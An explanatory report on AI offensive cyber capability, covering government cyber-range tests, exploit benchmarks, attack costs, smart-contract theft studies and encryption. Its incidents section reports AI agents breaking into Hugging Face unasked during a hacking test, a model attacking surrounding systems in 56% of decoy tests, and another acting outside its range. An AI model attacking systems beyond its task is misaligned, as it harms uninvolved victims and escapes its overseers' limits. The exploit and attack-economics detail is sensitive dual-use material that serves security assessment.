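Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes three separate networks with their own accounts, for corporate work, management and research. Administrators have a dedicated workstation, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and each computer runs software that looks for malicious activity. The American security firm SpecterOps helped build the range, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design. AISI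 gave the models the goal of gaining administrator control of the research network and left them to work out how. Unlike in The Last Ones, nobody had planted a route to the goal.

*OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* (Mathur) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 that it finished, and an infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Twelve runs is a small sample, but luck is unlikely to explain GPT-6.2 Astra's result, because a model with a true success rate of 75% would succeed in all 12 only about 3% of the time.

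How the two models succeeded is arguably more important than their score. AISI saw both form theories about how the defences worked, design experiments to test those theories, and build their own tools, which it hadn't seen models do in its earlier cyber ranges. Skilled human researchers work in much the same way when they have no known flaw to exploit.

The test was still easier than attacking a well-run bank. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. The range had automatic protection on its computers but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an attack. AISI had also turned off a Windows feature that protects stored login details, because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software was missing updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was small and had no real employees. A setup error also let the models reach more internal systems at the start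 than AISI had intended, although they had no login details.

For a bank, the missing security team is probably the biggest of these problems, because a team would have a lot of time to notice a model that spends 15 hours running experiments on a network. The setup error matters less because it put the models roughly where a criminal would be after taking over one employee's computer, which criminals often do by deceiving the employee.

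In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warns against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. He also notes that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, which have outdated systems and forgotten machines. AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling" in a statement quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). It thinks that better tools around the model, a bigger budget or a human helper could improve the results.

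### Flaws in real software

Simulated networks contain real software, but a tester still decides how to put it together. Irregular, a security firm that tested GPT-6 Astra in cooperation with OpenAI, set it 226 challenges on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its findings included a zero-day in a widely used database that would let an attacker on the same network run commands on the server.

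| Irregular's predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The zeros in the bottom row are the best evidence against superhuman skill. Irregular says that the abilities it saw "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets." But this evidence is limited, because GPT-6 Astra solved more of the hard challenges than the medium ones, so Irregular's difficulty ratings are not a very good guide to which challenges the model can solve.

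OpenAI reached a more alarming conclusion about the same model, rating it "Critical" in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra is the first OpenAI model to receive that rating. The rating means that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws and develop exploits for them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In assessments led by human experts, Astra built an attack that broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to go from an ordinary user's privileges to full control.

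The two companies may mean different things by "hardened". OpenAI doesn't name the browser or the operating system, and Irregular doesn't explain what makes a target fully hardened. It's also unclear how much the experts who led OpenAI's assessments helped the model. OpenAI has an interest in describing its model as powerful, but the rating also obliged it to add safeguards and restrict access.

Irregular's results on evasion are especially relevant to banks. On shorter tasks, GPT-6 Astra averaged a 100% success rate in simulated network attacks, up from 94% for an older model, and 100% in finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85%. On evasion it scored 52%, against the older model's 51%. Bailey's doubt about whether models can work covertly therefore still looks reasonable, even though some of the other limits he described in July have weakened. Attackers who get much better at breaking in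 without getting better at hiding gain most against organisations that don't monitor their networks.

By late 2026, the best models could do work that used to take an experienced specialist, on targets that nobody had made easier for them. That makes them better than most human attackers, but not necessarily better than the best. The Zero Energy results compare models only with each other, and the five months were the time needed to build the network, not to break into it. A fair comparison would give an elite human team the same network and starting point, and several weeks to work.

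### What an attack costs, and how long it takes

Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that an attack with Mythos costs $5,000 to $10,000, assuming it uses about 100 million tokens, which is also the limit AISI set for each attempt at The Last Ones. This is the cost of one attempt, whether or not it succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, one success takes 1/*p* attempts on average. At a success rate of 3 in 10, that is 3.3 attempts, or about $17,000 to $33,000 for each network taken over.

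The success rate of 3 in 10 is uncertain because it comes from only ten attempts. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%, so the cost per success could be from about $8,000 to $150,000.

The same calculation for the other models shows how quickly the cost fell. Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that an attack with GPT-5.5 costs about a fifth as much as one with Mythos. The Zero Energy costs are the median costs AISI reported for successful runs.

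| Model and range | Cost of one run | Successful runs | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, earlier version, The Last Ones | $5,000–$10,000 | 3 of 10 | $17,000–$33,000 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version, The Last Ones | $5,000–$10,000 | 6 of 10 | $8,000–$17,000 |
| GPT-5.5, The Last Ones | $1,000–$2,000 | 3 of 10 | $3,300–$6,700 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Zero Energy | $429 | 11 of 11 | $429 |
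| GPT-6.2 Astra, Zero Energy | $168 | 12 of 12 | $168 |

Suppose a human specialist charges $200 an hour. The 20 hours that AISI allows for The Last Ones would cost $4,000, so in April 2026 hiring a person would have been cheaper than running Mythos. GPT-5.5 cost about as much as the person. By December, GPT-6.2 Astra was taking over a harder network for less than $200.

Some of that fall in cost may not be real. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens at about $2.30 per million, while Aldasoro and colleagues' estimate for Mythos implies $50 to $100 per million. Mythos is an expensive model, but the gap may also come from how repeated text was priced. An agent rereads much of its earlier work at every step, and AI companies usually charge far less for text that a model has just processed. If Aldasoro and colleagues didn't allow for that discount, an attack with Mythos cost less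 than they estimated.

All these figures also leave out what a criminal would have to pay to get into the network in the first place and to obtain a capable model that would assist with the attack. OpenAI doesn't sell Astra with its safeguards switched off. Still, computing costs of a few hundred dollars wouldn't deter anyone who hoped to steal from a bank.

GPT-6.2 Astra is probably faster than a single expert, though perhaps not by much. The median run at Zero Energy took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours, according to Help Net Security. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. A human expert would presumably need more than 20 hours, since Zero Energy is harder than The Last Ones. The model can also run overnight. An attack that starts when the office closes at six in the evening would typically finish at about half past nine the next morning, while 20 hours of human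 work takes two and a half working days.

### Attacks on real organisations

In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it had disrupted an espionage campaign that used its model Claude. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, reports about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the operation independently. The attackers broke into several targets, according to Newsmax's *Foreign Spies Deploying AI in Cyberattacks* (2025).

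AI did 80% to 90% of the work in this campaign, so it was not fully autonomous, although Newsmax calls it the start of "fully autonomous" attacks. The work left to people could include the most important decisions, such as whom to attack and what to steal. The campaign is better evidence of how many targets AI lets attackers pursue than of how skilled the AI is. A few people could attack 30 organisations because AI did most of the work, and they succeeded against only some of them.

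In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. No one had asked them to attack the company. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks afterwards. It then built a simulated version of the hardest tasks, with decoy targets, to see whether models would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards in customers' versions, tried to attack those systems in 56% of the tests, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

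AISI had a similar problem on a smaller scale while comparing two cyber ranges, using seven models and 122 runs. It had given the agents live internet access so that they could download tools. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol took two actions outside the range while looking for a way into it. AISI had named several systems as off limits but hadn't told the agents exactly how they could use the internet, and it thinks this omission may have contributed.

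The Hugging Face break-in is evidence that AI agents can succeed outside simulations, since the victim was a real company that hadn't volunteered as a target. It also shows that agents can attack a victim that no person chose. But the agents were working on a hacking test, and neither case involved an agent deciding to steal money.

Criminals and spies now have a ready-made tool for AI attacks called ARTEX. It uses AI agents for penetration testing, which means attacking a company's network at the company's request to find weak points. It relies on outside models, such as Claude, GPT and DeepSeek. Its developer published it in July 2026 and withdrew it on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies still circulate. NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* summarises an FBI alert dated 13 November that warned about ARTEX. Attackers had used it since at least August against governments, banks,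 hospitals, manufacturers and others.

The FBI wrote that ARTEX can take an intruder from choosing a target to privileged access "in under three hours", as quoted in Anews' *FBI warns hackers using AI-powered tool to automate cyberattacks worldwide* (2026). IBTimes Australia's *FBI Sounds Alarm as Artex AI Hacking Tool Breaches Networks* reports that this was the fastest case, not the average. Many organisations count on having days, or at least many hours, to find an intruder. If an attack this fast starts at midnight, the intruder may have privileged access before anyone reads the first alert.

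In two hacking campaigns, the attackers compromised far fewer organisations than they targeted. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* cites the security firm CrowdStrike, which counted more than 200 organisations that a Chinese espionage group attacked with ARTEX and at least nine that it compromised, or about 4.5%. In October another group broke into ConnectWise, which supplies software for managing other companies' computers, and tried to sign in to the Microsoft accounts of more than 2,250 of its customers. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* stresses that these were attempts, not breaches. The security firm Huntress found that the group had compromised at least 162 customers, or about 7%.

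A success rate of 4.5% is enough for an attacker who doesn't care which organisation he gets into, though it would be poor for an elite team that had chosen one target. Aldasoro and colleagues put the cost of an attack with the cheapest models at $50 to $100, so at that success rate each compromised organisation would cost about $1,100 to $2,200. The attackers seem to prefer cheap models. The FBI found that Chinese models were the most common on the ARTEX installations it examined, particularly DeepSeek's low-cost Flash family. Most of these attackers therefore weren't using anything like GPT-6 Astra, so their results are weak evidence of what they could do with it.

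AI's advantage over human attackers is clearest in how many targets it can attack at once. In South Korea, police arrested seven people over attacks on more than 90 organisations, in which the gang stole about 8.2 million records. The gang used ARTEX for most of the attacks. In the ConnectWise case, the attackers reached some of their targets by breaking into a shared supplier, and criminals could already scan thousands of networks automatically. But a scanner only finds possible weaknesses, and a person then has to work out how to use each one. ARTEX passes much of that work to AI agents, and the FBI says that people with little technical skill can use it to attack many targets at once.

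It's hard to know how often the agents succeed. Amazon's decoy systems recorded what seemed to be ARTEX agents at work in October and early November, but Amazon couldn't verify the agents' reported successes on other systems. Researchers also found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels open to the internet, but couldn't tell how many belonged to criminals.

A Chinese-speaking attacker used ARTEX and Claude agents to attack victims including three large South Korean banks (Shinhan, KB Kookmin and Hana), and obtained the personal data of about 67,000 people. IBTimes Australia reports that the institutions lacked basic protections such as multi-factor authentication, so the attack doesn't show whether AI could breach a well-defended bank. The reported loss was data, not money.

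## How well AI agents exploit smart contracts

Exploiting a smart contract moves money directly, so researchers can measure an AI attacker's success in dollars. By contrast, an intruder who takes over a company's network still has to turn that control into money.

Researchers test AI agents' attacks on a copy of the blockchain. A public blockchain's code and balances are open to everyone, so a researcher can recreate it as it stood at a chosen moment on a computer cut off from the real network. Peng and colleagues explain that Ethereum's software handles one transaction at a time and always produces the same result from the same starting point. If an attack empties a contract in the copy, the same transactions would have emptied the real contract at that moment, provided no other transaction got in first. The researcher then converts the change in the attacker's balance into dollars. Outsiders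 can't copy a bank's payment system this way, so nobody has a comparable figure for banks.

### Repeating past thefts

Xiao, Killian and colleagues, whose research for Anthropic prompted Schneier's comments, used this method to build SCONE-bench. It contains 405 contracts that thieves exploited between 2020 and 2025 on Ethereum and two similar blockchains. They took the contracts from DeFiHackLabs, a public collection of past attacks rewritten as programs anyone can rerun. They left out thefts that depended on stolen private keys or deceived employees, because their agents could not attempt those.

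In each test, an agent got the code of the flawed contract and some facts such as its token balances. It had an hour to find the flaw itself, write an attack and try it out on the copy. It started with a million units of the blockchain's own currency (a million ether was worth more than a billion dollars in 2025). To succeed, it had to gain at least 0.1 units, so that it couldn't pass by making a tiny profit on ordinary trades.

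Xiao and colleagues tested ten AI models and gave each eight tries per contract. Between them, the models exploited 207 of the 405 contracts (51%) and took $550.1 million in simulated money. But people had written online about many of the real thefts from these contracts before the models were trained, so the models might have reproduced attacks from their training data.

A stricter test used only contracts that thieves had exploited after a model's training data ended (June 2025 for Claude Opus 4.5 and March 2025 for the other models). Together, Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 exploited 19 of these 34 contracts (56%), worth up to $4.6 million. Opus 4.5 alone succeeded on 13 of the 20 that thieves had exploited after its cutoff. The success rate was no lower than on the full set, which suggests that the models weren't relying mainly on memory.

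The dollar figure is much less informative than the success rate. Two contracts made up 92% of the $4.6 million, which leaves about $370,000 for the other 17, an average of about $22,000 each. Opus 4.5 took $3.7 million, of which $3.5 million came from one of the two, called FPC. GPT-5 exploited the same flaw but took only $1.12 million. Opus 4.5 got more because it went on to attack every pool of money that the flaw exposed. The success rate doesn't capture this difference in skill, but without FPC, Opus 4.5's total would have been about $200,000.

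Xiao and colleagues report that the money AI agents could take doubled every 1.3 months over the previous year. They measured dollars because attackers care about money rather than the number of flaws they find, but they admit that a few large thefts dominate the total. They also found that the takings depended mostly on how much a contract held and hardly at all on how complicated it was, so one rich contract with a simple flaw could produce a huge jump in the trend. The share of newer contracts the agents exploited is better evidence of progress, and it rose from 2% to 56% in a year.

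Xiao and colleagues conclude that AI agents could have carried out more than half of 2025's blockchain exploits by themselves. Their conclusion applies only to attacks on contract code, because they excluded attacks that relied on stolen keys or deception. They also gave their agents contracts they knew to be flawed, whereas a criminal would first have to find those contracts among millions of others.

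### Searching for new flaws

Xiao and colleagues then ran a test closer to what a criminal would do. They started with the 9.4 million contracts put on the Binance Smart Chain blockchain between April and October 2025. They kept only contracts for tokens that had published source code, recent trades and at least $1,000 available for trading. This left 2,849 contracts, none with a known flaw. On 3 October they ran Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 once on each contract, again in simulation.

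Both agents found two previously unknown flaws, and their attacks took $3,694 in total.

One contract issued a token that paid existing holders a share of every trade. Its developers had added a calculator to show holders what they would earn from a trade, but forgot to make it read-only, so each use credited the user with extra tokens. The agent used the calculator repeatedly and sold the extra tokens for about $2,500.

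The other contract let anyone launch a new token. It collected fees when people traded the token and set aside a share for a recipient the token's creator was supposed to name. If the creator named nobody, anyone could withdraw that share, and the agent withdrew about $1,000.

These flaws are the best evidence in the study that AI agents can steal without copying an earlier thief, but finding them did not require superhuman skill. A human attacker independently found the fee flaw four days later and took about $1,000. An anonymous volunteer found the calculator flaw while Xiao and colleagues were arranging to rescue the money, and returned it to its owners.

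The agents' big advantage over humans was the number of contracts they could check. Running GPT-5 on all 2,849 contracts cost $3,476. At the $200 an hour assumed earlier, the same money would pay a human specialist for about 17 hours, or 22 seconds per contract.

### How much a flaw has to be worth

The scan cost $1.22 per contract, and GPT-5 found one flaw for every 1,425 contracts. If *c* is the cost of scanning one contract and *h* is the fraction of scans that find a flaw the agent can exploit, then each flaw costs *c*/*h* to find. The attacker breaks even when the average flaw is worth that much:

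break-even value = *c*/*h* = $1.22 × 1,425 ≈ $1,738

The two flaws were worth an average of $1,847 each, so the profit was $109 per flaw, or $218 for the whole scan. Small changes in the price or the success rate would greatly change the profit.

| Scenario | Cost per contract | Contracts scanned per flaw found | Break-even value per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 in October 2025 | $1.22 | 1,425 | $1,738 |
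| Half the price | $0.61 | 1,425 | $869 |
| A tenth of the price | $0.12 | 1,425 | $174 |
| Twice as many flaws found | $1.22 | 712 | $869 |
| Half the price and twice as many flaws | $0.61 | 712 | $435 |
| A fifth as many flaws found | $1.22 | 7,123 | $8,690 |

Two flaws are too few to give a reliable success rate, so the 95% confidence interval for the cost per flaw is wide, from about $480 to $14,000. The scan's income and costs were roughly the same size, but the results don't show that scanning was reliably profitable.

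The calculator flaw would have been worth nearly $19,000 in June, when more money was available to trade against the token. An attacker who found both flaws then would have made about $20,000 at the same cost of $3,476.

Xiao and colleagues expect the cost per flaw to fall sharply. Most of the money went on contracts where the agent found nothing, and an attacker could use cheap automatic checks to skip many of them. The amount of text that Claude models read and wrote for a successful exploit also fell by about two-thirds over four generations. But that figure covers only successful runs. A better model might take as long as an older one to examine a contract with no flaw, and those contracts account for most of the cost.

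The $3,476 doesn't account for the work of building the agent, the fees for real transactions or the difficulty of keeping stolen money. But a real thief would probably target contracts that hold more money than these did. The median loss was $49,000 among the past thefts that Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) could value in *CyberChainBench*. One theft of that size would pay for about 40,000 scans at GPT-5's price.

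### When others are searching too

The break-even calculation assumes that nobody else finds the flaw first. *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation* (Gervais and Zhou, 2025) calculates what happens when attackers and defenders search the same contracts with the same tools. Their system, A1, gives an AI model access to a contract's code and a copy of the blockchain, and tells it what went wrong after each failed attack. In the summer of 2025 they tried A1 with six models on 36 past thefts, and at least one model succeeded on 26.

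Suppose a fraction *ρ* of contracts have a flaw worth *V*, and scanning one contract costs *c*. The attacker and the defender are equally likely to find a flaw first. An attacker who wins takes all of *V*. The defender here is an outsider who reports the flaw and receives a reward, called a bug bounty, equal to a fraction *b* of what was at risk. Their average profits per scan are:

attacker: *ρV*/2 − *c*

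defender: *ρbV*/2 − *c*

The attacker breaks even when a flaw is worth 2*c*/*ρ*, and the defender when it is worth 2*c*/(*bρ*). Gervais and Zhou use a cost of $3 per scan (*c*), one flawed contract in 1,000 (*ρ*) and a bounty of 10% (*b*), so the attacker breaks even at $6,000 and the defender at $60,000.

The gap between attackers and defenders grows as each side spends its earnings on more scanning. A $100,000 theft pays for about 33,000 more scans, compared with 3,300 for a $10,000 bounty on the same flaw. Gervais and Zhou conclude that attackers will dominate unless bounties approach the full value at risk or defence becomes about ten times cheaper.

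Competition also reduces attackers' profits. If the attacker in Xiao and colleagues' scan had lost half the flaws to someone else, the break-even value would have doubled to $3,476 and the attacker would have made a loss. This is plausible, given how soon other people found both flaws. With ten equally fast searchers, Gervais and Zhou's break-even value rises from $6,000 to $30,000. But competition doesn't protect the contract's users, who lose their money whichever attacker gets there first.

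The tenfold disadvantage applies to bounty hunters, not to a contract's owner. An owner stands to lose all of *V* and can scan the contract before launch, when there is no race. On Gervais and Zhou's figures, a $3 scan is worthwhile if the contract will hold more than *c*/*ρ*, or $3,000, which is half the attacker's break-even value. If the scan catches only half of all flaws, the owner breaks even at $6,000, the same as the attacker. Owners therefore have good reason to scan their contracts, even if bounty hunters have little. However, a scan that finds no flaws doesn't prove that the contract is secure.

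Gervais and Zhou also studied how quickly a searcher has to act. They could measure how long a flaw had been open before the theft in 19 cases, and in about half of them it was more than 24 days. For o3-pro, OpenAI's best model in the study, the chance of finding a working exploit in time to beat the thief is 46.5% if the search starts at once and 21% if it starts a week late. Their summary makes the drop look larger, from 86–89% to 6–21%, because the first range is only the chance of finishing in time, whereas the second also includes the chance that the model finds a working exploit at all.

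### EVMbench and the 22 fresh thefts

In February 2026 OpenAI, the crypto investment firm Paradigm and the security firm OtterSec published EVMbench, which tests whether AI agents can find, fix and exploit flaws in smart contracts. It uses 120 flaws from 40 past audits in which independent specialists competed to find mistakes in the code. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities*, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest at finding flaws, with 45.6%, and GPT-5.3-Codex scored highest at exploiting them, with 72.2% on a selected subset.

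The models had improved quickly. The Paypers' *OpenAI and Paradigm launch EVMbench smart contract benchmark* reports that GPT-5, which is about six months older, scored 31.9% on the same exploit tasks. When work on the test began, the best models could exploit less than 20% of the most serious flaws, Alpin Yukseloglu of Paradigm said, according to Help Net Security's *Open-source benchmark EVMbench tests how well AI agents handle smart contract exploits*.

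Agents scored higher on exploiting flaws than on finding them, but this doesn't show that exploiting a given flaw is easier than finding it. The exploit score covers only 24 flaws, which the designers had picked as suitable for the task, while the detection score covers all 120. In the detection task, an agent also had to list every serious flaw in a large body of code, and some agents stopped after finding one. A thief could stop after one too, so the detection score makes agents look less dangerous than they are.

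Peng and colleagues reran EVMbench with more combinations of models and supporting software. They also tested agents on the 22 recent thefts mentioned earlier, all of which took place after the models were released. On the old audits, their best agent scored 61.1% for exploitation, not far below the original result. On the 22 new thefts, five agents each made one attempt per theft, and none of the 110 attempts made a profit.

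The agents had six hours per theft and a copy of the blockchain from just before the real attack. They spent most of the time reading code and looking up balances without settling on a plan. Some didn't understand how the contract depended on other contracts, some gave up after several failed transactions, and others couldn't put the necessary steps in the right order. Yet Opus 4.6 had found the flaw in 13 of the 20 cases (65%) that Peng and colleagues could grade.

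The 65% is an average of very easy and very hard cases. All or nearly all the agents found six of the 22 flaws, and no agent found four others, which mostly involved several contracts interacting. Peng and colleagues didn't penalise false alarms, so an agent could improve its score by reporting many suspected flaws, even if many weren't real. They point out that an auditor would waste time checking the false ones. False alarms matter less to a thief, who can test each suspected flaw on a copy of the blockchain and discard the ones that don't pay.

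### Why the results conflict

Xiao and colleagues' agents exploited 19 of 34 recent contracts, while Peng and colleagues' agents exploited none of 22. Peng and colleagues used newer models, so the models can't be the reason for the gap, but the tests differed in several other ways. CyberChainBench, the later test by Huang and colleagues, is a useful comparison because it also runs attacks on copies of real blockchains.

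| Test | Help for the agent | Time and tries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCONE-bench, contracts exploited after training | A million ether or BNB; a tool for finding the best trades | One hour, best of eight | 19 of 34 exploited, by three models combined |
| Peng and colleagues' 22 thefts | None | Six hours, one try | None exploited |
| CyberChainBench | The type of flaw and where it is in the code | 30 minutes, with repeated testing | Best agent took 43.7% of what the real thieves took, on average |

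Hints can greatly increase an agent's success rate. In EVMbench, GPT-5.2 exploited 62.5% of the flaws without help, 76.4% after the testers described how the flaw worked, and 95.8% with further hints based on the grading. So CyberChainBench's 43.7% shouldn't be compared directly with Peng and colleagues' zero. Hints don't explain the SCONE-bench result, though, because those agents also had to find the flaw for themselves.

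**Starting funds** are a more likely explanation. Many DeFi attacks need a large sum for a few seconds, for example to push a token's price up or down. A real thief can borrow it with a *flash loan*, which a smart contract will make to anyone without collateral. The borrower must repay the loan within the same transaction, or the whole transaction is cancelled. Thieves with little money can therefore carry out these attacks, but they need several extra steps to arrange the loan and get the right tokens. Peng and colleagues' agents had to do this, and it was one of the things they failed at. An agent that starts with a million ether can skip much of this work.

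**More tries** and feedback between them also help. If a single try worked 8.3% of the time, eight independent tries would have a 50% chance of at least one success. In Gervais and Zhou's tests, o3-pro succeeded in 13.9% of runs with one turn to write an attack, and in 54.2% with up to five turns and feedback on what had gone wrong. But tries and feedback can't be the whole explanation. At 8.3% per try, 110 independent tries should have produced about nine successes rather than none, and Peng and colleagues' agents could also test their attacks as they went along.

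**Training data** probably explains less of the agents' success than Peng and colleagues suspected. They worried that models had seen EVMbench's answers in training, because about 36 of its 40 audits took place before August 2025. However, their agents were better at finding flaws in the new thefts than in the old audits, although this may be because each theft involved only one flaw. Xiao and colleagues' agents also did well on contracts exploited after the models' training had ended.

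The models' memory of past hacks may do more to inflate the dollar totals. Gervais and Zhou removed all the working code from some contracts and asked the models to name the flaw. In most cases the models could no longer identify it. But three of the six confidently named the right flaw in Uranium, a trading service robbed years before. Uranium accounted for $8.59 million of the $9.33 million that A1 took.

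Chance could also explain some of the difference. Peng and colleagues ran most tests only once, and their best score for GPT-5.3-Codex on the EVMbench exploits was 49.7%, compared with 72.2% in the original study. The 110 attempts also cover only 22 thefts, so they are weaker evidence than 110 independent tests would be. If all five agents tend to fail on the same contracts, agents could still be able to exploit up to about 13% of such contracts, which is far below 56%.

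Settling the question would require running the same agents on the same contracts and changing one condition at a time. Until then, the two results are best read as describing different attackers. Peng and colleagues measured what an ordinary coding agent does without help. A serious criminal would write the software for flash loans and trades once, give it to every agent, and let each one try many times. SCONE-bench is closer to testing that kind of attacker, although it gives agents a million free ether, which is more generous than any loan a thief could count on.

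### Later models

Huang and colleagues published CyberChainBench in June 2026, three months after Peng and colleagues finished testing. It includes results for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Huang's team tested exploitation on 200 past thefts and, where they could, used versions of the models without the usual safety filters.

Each agent was scored on how much it took as a percentage of what the real thief took, capped at 100% per theft. GPT-5.5 averaged 43.7%, at $2.39 per case, and Opus 4.7 averaged 42.3%. GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released the previous December, averaged 17.5%. An agent typically spent a long time making no money, then worked out the flaw and took nearly everything within a few steps.

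GPT-5.5 scored almost the same as GPT-5.4 (43.3%), but it took $57.4 million in total, compared with $25.3 million for GPT-5.4. One or two large contracts could account for the whole difference, as FPC did for Opus 4.5, which is another reason to be wary of trends measured in dollars.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether agents could find the flaws without being told where they were. GPT-5.5 found them in 37.5% of cases. Multiplying this rate by its exploit score suggests that, working alone, it would take about 16% of what the real thieves took. The true figure could well be higher, because flaws that are easy to find may also be easy to exploit, and agents got no credit for finding a flaw if they gave the wrong type or location.

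Some of these thefts may have been in the models' training data. Huang and colleagues treat thefts from January 2025 onwards as too recent for the models to have seen, but Anthropic gives a training cutoff of June 2025 for Opus 4.5, an earlier model than Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7's exploit score fell only from 44.9% on the older thefts to 38.8% on the newer ones, and the drop might have been larger with a later dividing date.

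Nearly every theft in CyberChainBench took place in a single transaction, so the results are weak evidence of how well agents can carry out attacks that unfold over hours or days, such as buying enough votes to change a DeFi service's rules. Gervais and Zhou's agents did badly on thefts that depended on time passing, although their system wasn't designed for these.

Criminals may not need the most expensive models. DeepSeek V4 Pro, from the Chinese company whose cheaper models were popular with ARTEX users, scored 36.6% at $0.37 per case. GPT-5.5 scored only about a fifth higher and cost more than six times as much. The gap was wider on thefts of medium difficulty, which often involve flash loans. GPT-5.5 scored 50.5% on these and DeepSeek scored 36.9%.

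These tests cannot show that an agent outdoes the best human thieves, because they all use flaws that people had already found, and CyberChainBench gives no credit for stealing more than the original thief did. Only searches for new flaws could show this, but the October 2025 scan used models that are now more than a year old.

Huang and colleagues didn't test Mythos. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview was far better than earlier models at building complete attacks, the step where Peng and colleagues' agents failed. Cheng and colleagues work for Anthropic, which developed Mythos, but Epoch AI, an independent research group, also found that Mythos was much better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits. Both findings concern software in general, and skill at attacking browsers may not carry over fully to manipulating token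 prices. Still, GPT-5.5's 43.7% probably understates what the best models could do to smart contracts by the end of 2026.

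## Whether AI could break the encryption

None of the smart contract attacks in those tests involved forging a signature or working out a private key. An AI system that could do either wouldn't need a flaw in a contract, because it could empty almost any private wallet whose public key it knew.

Banks and blockchains use cryptography somewhat differently. When a customer opens her bank's website, her browser checks a digital signature to confirm that the site is genuine, and the two computers then encrypt their messages with a shared key, as Anthropic's *discovering cryptographic weaknesses* explains. Bitcoin also relies on signatures but doesn't encrypt its ledger.

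A thief might find a private key by searching faster, discovering a better mathematical method, or exploiting a programmer's mistake. AI does very little to speed up the search, but it could help a lot with the other two.

### Searching for a key

Bitcoin and Ethereum use elliptic-curve cryptography. The private key is a number with up to 256 binary digits, and the wallet multiplies a fixed point on a curve by that number to get the public key. The multiplication takes a fraction of a second, but nobody knows a practical way to reverse it on an ordinary computer.

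A thief doesn't have to try all 2²⁵⁶ numbers. The best known general attack computes a long series of points on the curve and waits for two to coincide, which reveals the key. This takes about 2¹²⁸ steps, the square root of the number of possible keys. Coincidences come surprisingly early for the same reason that two people in a group of 23 will probably share a birthday. At 10²¹ steps a second, the search would take:

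2¹²⁸ ≈ 3.4 × 10³⁸ steps

3.4 × 10³⁸ ÷ 10²¹ ≈ 3.4 × 10¹⁷ seconds ≈ 11 billion years

That speed is higher than a thief is likely to reach. All the world's Bitcoin mining machines together made roughly 10²¹ guesses a second in 2025, and each guess is a much simpler calculation than a step on the curve.

Even if AI designed chips a thousand times faster, the search would still take 11 million years. Greater intelligence doesn't help with the guessing either, because a properly generated key is random and has no pattern to learn. It does help with guessing passwords, because people choose ones they can remember.

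A new method could make the encryption breakable. If it halved the exponent, leaving 2⁶⁴ steps, the same machines would find the key in about a fiftieth of a second. Even if it needed 2⁹⁵ steps, they would find one key in a little over a year.

### What mathematicians have proved

Nobody has proved that such a method doesn't exist. In 1997 the cryptographer Victor Shoup proved that no method that only combines points and compares the results can do much better than 2¹²⁸ steps, but a method that used some special feature of the curve might be faster.

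Mathematicians have already found shortcuts of this kind for RSA, an older system that also protects online banking. Breaking RSA means finding the two prime numbers multiplied to make the public key. The known methods are so much better than simple searching that an RSA key now needs at least 2,048 bits, compared with 256 for an elliptic curve. Breaking a 2,048-bit key with these methods would still take many trillions of years, according to Metz in *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer*.

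Confidence in both systems comes mainly from experts having searched for decades without finding a practical, faster way to break them. Solving the P versus NP problem, which asks whether finding the answers to certain mathematical questions is much harder than checking them, might not settle whether the systems are secure. If finding answers isn't much harder, the effect on cryptography would depend on how efficient the new methods were, as Knodel (2026) points out in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put*. If it is much harder, the elliptic-curve problem could still be one of the easier ones.

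Designers do publish security proofs, but a typical proof shows only that anyone who could break the scheme could also solve a certain mathematical problem. The guarantee therefore depends on the assumption that the problem is hard. Even if it is, a "non-tight" proof doesn't rule out the scheme being considerably easier to break than the problem is to solve. According to the cr.yp.to blog (2026), the designers of Kyber, the basis of a new US standard called ML-KEM, admit that their proof is non-tight.

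Some proofs are wrong. In 2026 an AI model found an error in the published proof for KINDI, an encryption scheme that was once a candidate for a US standard.

### What AI has found

*Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI*, a review from March 2026, stated that language models could find mistakes in cryptographic code, but its claim that they could not attack the mathematics was out of date within months.

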